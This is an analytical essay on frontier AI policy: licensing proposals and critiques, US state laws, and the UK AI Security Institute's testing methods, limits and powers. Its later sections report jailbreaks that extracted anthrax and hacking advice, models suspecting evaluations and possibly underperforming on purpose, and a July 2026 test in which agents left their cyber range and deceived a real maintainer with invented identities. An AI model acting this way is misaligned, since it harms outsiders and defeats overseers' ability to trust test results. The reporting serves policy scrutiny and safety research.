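The third is enforcement. Voluntary certification could come first, but Anderljung and colleagues thought it would probably not be enough. A public authority could name offenders, fine them or bar them from the market. The strictest option is licensing. A deployment licence, like the approval of a new drug, would require the developer to show that it met the standards before releasing the model widely. A development licence would apply earlier and could require a risk assessment before training and protection against theft.

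The standards themselves would require a developer to assess each model's dangerous abilities and how reliably it can be controlled. Outside experts would examine it too, with enough access, time and money to do more than a superficial check. What happened next would depend on the risk:

- A model with no severe risk would need no extra restrictions.
- If the assessment was inconclusive, the developer would limit who could get the weights and watch the model closely, perhaps for a year.
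- A model that could help to design vaccines, but also pathogens that escape them, might be available only for safe uses or to users whose identity the developer had checked.
- A model that could design a pandemic pathogen and order its manufacture would not be released at all, and the developer should consider deleting it.

After release, the developer would repeat a lighter assessment about every three months and keep the ability to withdraw the model quickly.

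The paper is less clear about when licensing should apply. It reserves licensing for the highest-risk activities, where evidence suggests possible large-scale harm and other rules look inadequate, and warns that it could be excessive for the models of 2023. This caution is reasonable but hard to reconcile with the paper's argument that dangerous abilities can appear without warning. If they can, a government that waits for evidence may create its licensing system too late.

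### The dispute over licensing

Before publication, Leung and Anderljung agreed to let outsiders look for flaws in the proposal and gave them drafts. This led to a long critique by the AI researcher Jeremy Howard, *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), which argued that licensing would concentrate power in a few companies and could make society less safe.

Howard argues that a general-purpose model is like a computer: nobody can guarantee that it won't be misused. A developer that has to ensure safety must therefore keep the model to itself and sell a restricted service, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. If AI becomes extremely powerful, the people with full access, including anyone who steals a copy, will have an enormous advantage over everyone else. Licensing makes this worse, because a newcomer needs permission before it can build anything competitive. The industry would also have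 a strong incentive to capture the board that grants permission.

Developers of open models, whose weights anyone can download, would be hurt most. They can't promise safety on the same terms as a closed company, because any user can retrain the model and remove its safeguards. In a follow-up, *What policy makers need to know about AI* (2024), Howard adds that the largest companies rarely release their best models and mostly sell access to them. A law that regulates the release of models would therefore burden their open competitors more than it would burden them.

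Howard would regulate harmful uses instead, make the people responsible liable, and require disclosure when someone connects AI to sensitive infrastructure.

Anderljung and colleagues anticipated much of this. They acknowledge that licensing could centralise power and that regulators who depend on companies' expertise may come to favour those companies. Their remedies include subsidies for small developers, action against abuses of market dominance, and a waiting period before regulators can take jobs in the industry. They call open models an important public good, but would hold back those with potentially dangerous abilities until developers can show how to release them safely.

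These remedies do more to lower the cost of a licence than to address Howard's main worry. A subsidy helps a small firm apply, but the public still has no access to what the licensed companies keep in-house. Several of the authors, including Leung, also worked for companies that a licence could protect from competition. That is a good reason to want stronger remedies, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

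Howard's alternative has gaps too. He argues that developing a model can't be harmful, since a model does nothing until someone uses it. Yet he expects people to steal models through bribery and blackmail, which is a reason to regulate security long before release. Liability applies only after the harm, and only to people a court can reach, so it would be little use against a foreign government or after a pandemic. His case for waiting also relied on a forecast that put the chance of transformative artificial general intelligence by 2043 below 1 percent, which now looks far too low.

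Howard grants that if AI never becomes overwhelmingly powerful, society could live with the damage from licensing. The disagreement is therefore about extremely capable models, and depends largely on whether wide access would help defenders more than attackers. Howard thinks it would, because in computer security many people examining the same code find its flaws. Anderljung and colleagues leave the question open. Computer security may be a poor guide to biology, because developing and distributing a vaccine takes much longer than fixing a program. The case for licensing is therefore strongest for models that could help cause mass deaths, and weak for most others.

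### What the states enacted

None of the three American state laws on frontier AI requires a licence. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027, although some of the Illinois duties start a year later. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, calls the laws a de facto national standard because developers of advanced models operate in all three states.

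| Proposed in 2023 | State law in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Shared safety standards | Large developers write and publish their own safety frameworks |
| Registration | New York requires large developers to file a disclosure statement |
| Incident reports | Due within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York; also required in Illinois |
| Outside scrutiny | Illinois requires yearly independent audits from 2028 |
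| Penalties | Up to $1 million for a first violation in New York and Illinois, and $3 million for later ones |
| Licence to train or release a model | Not enacted |

The states went furthest in giving regulators information. Every three months, a large developer must normally send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally, according to the New York State Senate's bill text (2026). This fits the argument in *Frontier AI Regulation* that a model can be dangerous before its release. According to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*, a company must also file the disclosure statement before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in New York. The statement mainly covers the company's identity and owners, and the company doesn't have to prove that its model is safe.

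The states did much less about standards. New York requires a large developer to explain in a framework how it decides which abilities could be catastrophic and what it does about them, and then to follow that framework. A company with a lax framework could still comply with the law. California's rules on frameworks are identical, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

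In this respect the laws are closer to the 2020 paper on checkable claims than to the 2023 plan. Brundage and colleagues only wanted a task force to study third-party auditing, but Illinois now requires it by law. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from documenting how a company manages risk to showing that its processes work. But Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls it a compliance audit, and a company can follow its own rules and still build a dangerous model.

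The New York law avoids much of what Howard feared. It doesn't require newcomers to get permission, it places the heaviest duties only on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and it still lets developers publish their models' weights.

SB 53's weak point is its definition of a frontier model. It uses the threshold of 10²⁶ operations that Anderljung and colleagues suggested in 2023, but omits their suggestion that the threshold fall over time. The law would not cover a rich company that reached the same abilities with less computation. The policy analyst Dean Ball, who opposed an earlier Californian bill but supports SB 53, told Robert Wiblin in an interview that such thresholds will age poorly and that governments should regulate companies instead. New York's revenue test only partly solves the problem, because it applies only to companies that have already crossed the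 computing threshold.

The fines are also small. For a company just above the revenue limit, $1 million is 0.2 percent of annual revenue, so companies would probably comply more to avoid embarrassment than to avoid the fine.

From January 2028, a new office in New York's financial regulator must report each year on the incidents it has reviewed and can recommend changes to the law. If those reports describe serious harm that disclosure failed to prevent, they would be the kind of evidence that Anderljung and colleagues wanted before any government introduced licensing.

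## How the UK Institute tests models, and what its tests cannot settle

Leung has given two reasons why a government needs its own experts on dangerous AI models. The first is legitimacy. She told TIME in 2024 that she wanted decisions about these models made outside the companies, and in TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) she argued that such decisions had no really legitimate source "aside from governments". The second is speed. In The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), she said it kept her up at night how fast the technology moves compared with the governments that must react to it.

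A testing institute can help ministers react to a model sooner, because they already understand it. It does less for legitimacy, because the Institute measures what models can do but the companies still decide whether to release them.

### How the Institute gets access

The Institute can test an unreleased model only if the developer agrees. In 2023, the companies promised "early or priority access", but according to TIME, nobody had settled what those words meant.

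British officials first asked for the model weights. With the weights, they could have examined a model's inner workings, and perhaps questioned it about classified subjects on secure government computers. The companies refused because the weights were their most valuable property, and if they gave them to one government, others would ask too, including undemocratic ones. The officials soon found that they could run their planned tests through an ordinary chat interface. They dropped the request and privately conceded that it had been a mistake.

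But if a model stays on the company's computers, the company's employees could watch the tests. Some researchers worried that a company might then adjust its model to hide unsafe behaviour and pass. As a compromise, the two sides agreed that the companies would keep no logs of the Institute's tests and would not require individual testers to identify themselves.

The testers would not type classified information into the models, so they ask about a harmless virus instead of a dangerous one. Geoffrey Irving, the Institute's chief scientist, told TIME that a model able to give detailed advice on the harmless virus could do the same for the dangerous one. This is a sensible way to test general laboratory skill, though it presumably can't show whether a model can supply a particular secret.

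The Institute has since gained deeper access in some respects. It can have a developer's filters against cyber misuse switched off to see what the underlying model can do. In some tests it can also read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes out before answering. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, had the full chain of thought for three Anthropic models but not for OpenAI's GPT-5. The New York Times reports that the Institute's researchers also don't learn how the companies train their leading models. Their findings therefore depend partly on what each company chooses to show them.

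### Questions, attacks and trials with people

In *Our First Year* (November 2024), Leung and Oliver Ilott, then the Institute's director, described its three main testing methods. The quickest is an automated set of hundreds of questions, which gives a rough measure of a model's abilities. The measure is limited because a model can do well in a biology exam and still be little help to someone in a laboratory.

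In red-teaming, experts on a particular threat work through realistic scenarios with the model. A New York Times reporter watched four of them try to get instructions for making anthrax from a chatbot. It refused their direct requests. They then used an algorithm to send it thousands of prompts, and it eventually complied. The same team took about six hours to get hacking advice out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model.

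The third method is the human uplift study, which works much like a medical trial. Participants, such as novices or computer science undergraduates, attempt part of a potentially harmful task with the help of an AI model, and researchers measure whether the model improves their performance. This method comes closest to showing whether the model would make a real attacker more dangerous, which is what a government wants to know.

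The Institute also tests models as agents, which carry out a task over many steps with little supervision. To test whether an agent can carry out cyberattacks, it builds simulated computer networks, called cyber ranges, and tells the agent to break in. In the spring of 2026 it found that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could complete a 32-step attack on a corporate network much faster than a skilled human hacker, who would usually need 20 hours.

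None of this shows whether a model would cause harm of its own accord. To study that, Souly and colleagues had four models act as research assistants in a simulated AI company and looked for signs that they would sabotage safety research. The researchers chose this setting because AI companies increasingly rely on models for such research, and sabotage could make later models less safe.

### A joint test with the Americans

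In late 2024 the Institute and its American counterpart published their first joint test results, on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. According to MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes' first 'joint' test results* (2024), they ran "separate but complementary tests" of the model's abilities in biology, cyberattacks and software development, and of its safeguards. Because each team used its own tests, a weakness in one set was less likely to distort the overall result.

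TIME reports two main findings. The model outperformed every other model the two institutes had tested in software engineering of a kind that could speed up AI research. Testers could also "routinely" get around its safeguards with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model ignore its restrictions.

Anthropic released the model on 22 October, and US AISI and UK AISI (2024) published their technical report on 19 November, so the public learned of the weak safeguards four weeks after it could start using the model. The arrangement did not require Anthropic to strengthen the safeguards before release. Releasing it anyway was not necessarily reckless, because weak safeguards matter less when the model's abilities are modest, but a more dangerous model could have gone on sale under the same terms.

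The companies see more of the Institute's findings than the public does. Xander Davies, who leads the red team, told The New York Times that companies try to fix the problems his team finds and then report back. The Institute also works with the national security agencies, and it shares some of its research only with certain companies and parts of government. Outsiders may not know that a test took place. The Institute tested Google's Gemini Ultra before its release, but this became public only when TIME reported it in January 2025. Two people with knowledge of the test said it found no significant new risks.

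### Why a clean result is weak evidence

Leung and Ilott acknowledged that no single test is decisive, so the Institute combines several methods. They wrote that the results are not "government safety certificates" and that they "never endorse the safety of a particular AI model". The Institute also can't publish everything, because the results often contain sensitive material.

The Institute refuses to certify models because of the state of the science. Irving told TIME that evaluations were not good enough to "confidently rule out all risks". He said that more confidence would take far more resources, and that some of the necessary experiments could only happen inside the companies, given the access the Institute had then.

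A result also depends on how hard the testers try. The chatbot in the anthrax test would have passed if the team had stopped after the first refusals, but it failed because the team was able to make thousands more attempts. So a report that a model's safeguards held means little unless it also gives the time, skill and computing power the testers used to attack them, since a determined attacker may have more of all three.

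Models can often tell when they are being tested, and this limit has become more serious since 2024. Souly and colleagues measured whether models could distinguish an evaluation from real use. In November 2026 the Institute's directors told the Prime Minister that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had suspected a test in 85 percent of runs in one evaluation, according to Faisal's *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (2026). That suspicion makes good behaviour in those runs less reassuring, although it doesn't prove that the model changed its behaviour.

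This problem affects tests of a model's tendencies more than tests of its abilities. An agent that breaks into a simulated network has the skill to do so, whether or not it detects that the network is simulated. However, a model could deliberately do badly on a test of its abilities, and the test would then understate the danger.

In the same letter, de Zoete and Burnikell wrote that current safety techniques had "significant limitations" and that there was "no reliable evidence they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems" (quoted in The Straits Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). Better tests might show that a model is unsafe, but they wouldn't provide a way to fix it.

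### The incident of July 2026

In the summer of 2026 one of the Institute's own tests went wrong. The Institute was comparing two cyber ranges, using seven models in 122 runs. On 28 July its security staff noticed unusual data leaving a research system. They found that in 10 of the runs, agents had gone beyond the simulated network and acted against real people and organisations on the internet.

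The AI Security Institute's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, counts 19 such actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in a single run. Mythos 5 went out of bounds in 9 of its 43 runs, about a fifth. In the most serious case, an agent invented several identities to persuade the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. The maintainer refused. The Institute found no evidence of real-world harm.

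The agents had not escaped from their test environment. The Institute had given them internet access and had the developers' cyber filters switched off to measure their full abilities. Nobody had told them not to deceive outsiders. A mistake in some of the instructions also led the agent to conclude it couldn't solve the task within the rules, but in other runs it misbehaved with correct instructions. The Institute could not say for certain when the agent had detected that its actions were real.

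The Institute ended all the runs within an hour of the alert, but the behaviour had begun on 25 July. The Institute had no system for watching the test as it ran, and it admitted it had been too slow to reconsider open internet access as models improved. It has promised tighter network controls and live monitoring, and plans an outside review by METR, a group that evaluates AI models.

Country News' *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new breaches* treated the incident as a sign of lax safeguards around agent testing. That criticism is fair, though the Institute discovered the problem itself and published an unusually detailed account. The incident also supports Leung and Ilott's point that no single test is enough, because an exercise meant to measure hacking skill produced some of the clearest evidence so far that agents will deceive people to finish a task.

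### Shared tools and shared standards

The Institute has tried to make testing easier for others. In May 2024 it released Inspect, its software for running evaluations, as open source, and six months later it added dozens of ready-made tests. Other governments and some leading developers use Inspect. The Institute also funds outside research, including alignment research through a grant programme called the Alignment Project. It has an office in San Francisco, close to several of the companies whose models it tests.

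Common tools are more useful if governments agree on what they are looking for. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 28 international partners agreed that frontier AI models should not have certain abilities without suitable safeguards, including the ability to help with chemical and biological weapons and to evade human oversight. Sixteen companies also promised to identify, assess and manage the risks of their models. Leung and Ilott wrote that the Institute was still working with others to define specific thresholds. Without these, governments have no agreed point at which an alarming test result should lead them to act.

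By November 2024 ten countries or regions had similar institutes, and they were about to meet for the first time as an international network. The British and American institutes had agreed that April to make their work compatible, which led to the joint tests. The network has kept growing. Leung visited Australia in 2025 to meet government leaders, and Australia opened its own centre in 2026, though it is unclear how much her visit contributed.

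Britain's evaluation of Anthropic's Mythos model in April 2026 increased other countries' interest. According to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026), Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, said Britain would work with countries such as France, Germany and Canada. These countries have few frontier developers of their own, so sharing expertise is probably their cheapest way to form an independent view of American and Chinese models.

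### Testing by invitation

The most common criticism of the British model is that companies can refuse to have their models tested. In April 2026 the Institute was the only government body outside the United States with access to Mythos, and it published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records a minister telling the House of Lords in June that the Institute had also received another Anthropic model, Fable, before release. But by September, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports, Anthropic had declined to let the Institute test Mythos 5.1 before release, and people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that this had caused concern in government.

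Defenders of voluntary access can point out that it gave Britain a view of these models that almost no other government had. Britain also has little authority over companies based in the United States. A law could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but a company might then launch there late or not at all. The refusal in September weakens this defence because it shows that good relations don't guarantee access, even from a company that has cooperated closely before.

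The Institute's dependence on the companies' goodwill may also affect how it behaves once it has access. TIME reports that officials thought it far more important to keep the companies friendly than to antagonise them. Irving accepted that such a relationship was "hard to avoid" in a purely voluntary system. There is no public evidence that the Institute has softened a finding to please a company, and it says it has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested. But so many of the results are secret that outsiders would have trouble detecting a softened finding.

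The Institute cites security and intellectual property as reasons for secrecy. These are good reasons to withhold a method for making a weapon or breaking a safeguard, but weaker reasons to withhold whether a company fixed a serious problem before releasing a model. The Institute often doesn't disclose that either. Parliament has also had trouble getting answers. In a letter of 7 September, the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained that its July request to meet the Institute had gone unconfirmed for almost two months.

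The Institute also can't block a release. Leung and Ilott answered that companies are "ultimately responsible for the safety of their models", while evaluations give governments a basis for deciding whether to intervene. This arrangement works if the company wants to fix what the testers find, or if the government can intervene when it doesn't. Britain has relied on companies' willingness to act. When Anthropic kept Mythos from the public in April because of the model's hacking abilities, it did so voluntarily.

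### The powers that have not arrived

Leung did not think the voluntary arrangement was enough. In 2024 she and Ilott welcomed the government's plan to define the Institute's role in law, calling it "a critical step" towards the power and independence the Institute needed. Labour had also promised in its 2024 manifesto binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. Ritchie, in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, argues that the case for the promise has become stronger because it no longer rests on hypothetical abilities.

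The government has not taken a position on whether voluntary commitments are still sufficient. The chair of the Commons science committee put that question to ministers in early September 2026, in a letter published by UK Parliament. The AI minister, Narayan (2026), replying to a different committee on 23 September, wrote only that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

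The Prime Minister's announcement of 30 November gave the Institute no statutory footing or new powers. It included another £500 million, provided in the Budget, for testing frontier AI, strengthening cyber defences and protecting public services, but the Prime Minister's Office did not say how much would go to the Institute. The Institute is also to publish proposed international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami in December. The only bill in the announcement, on cyber security, sets rules for essential services, data centres and IT providers. Burnham asked frontier AI developers to be transparent and offered them independent evaluation by the Institute, which they remain free to decline.
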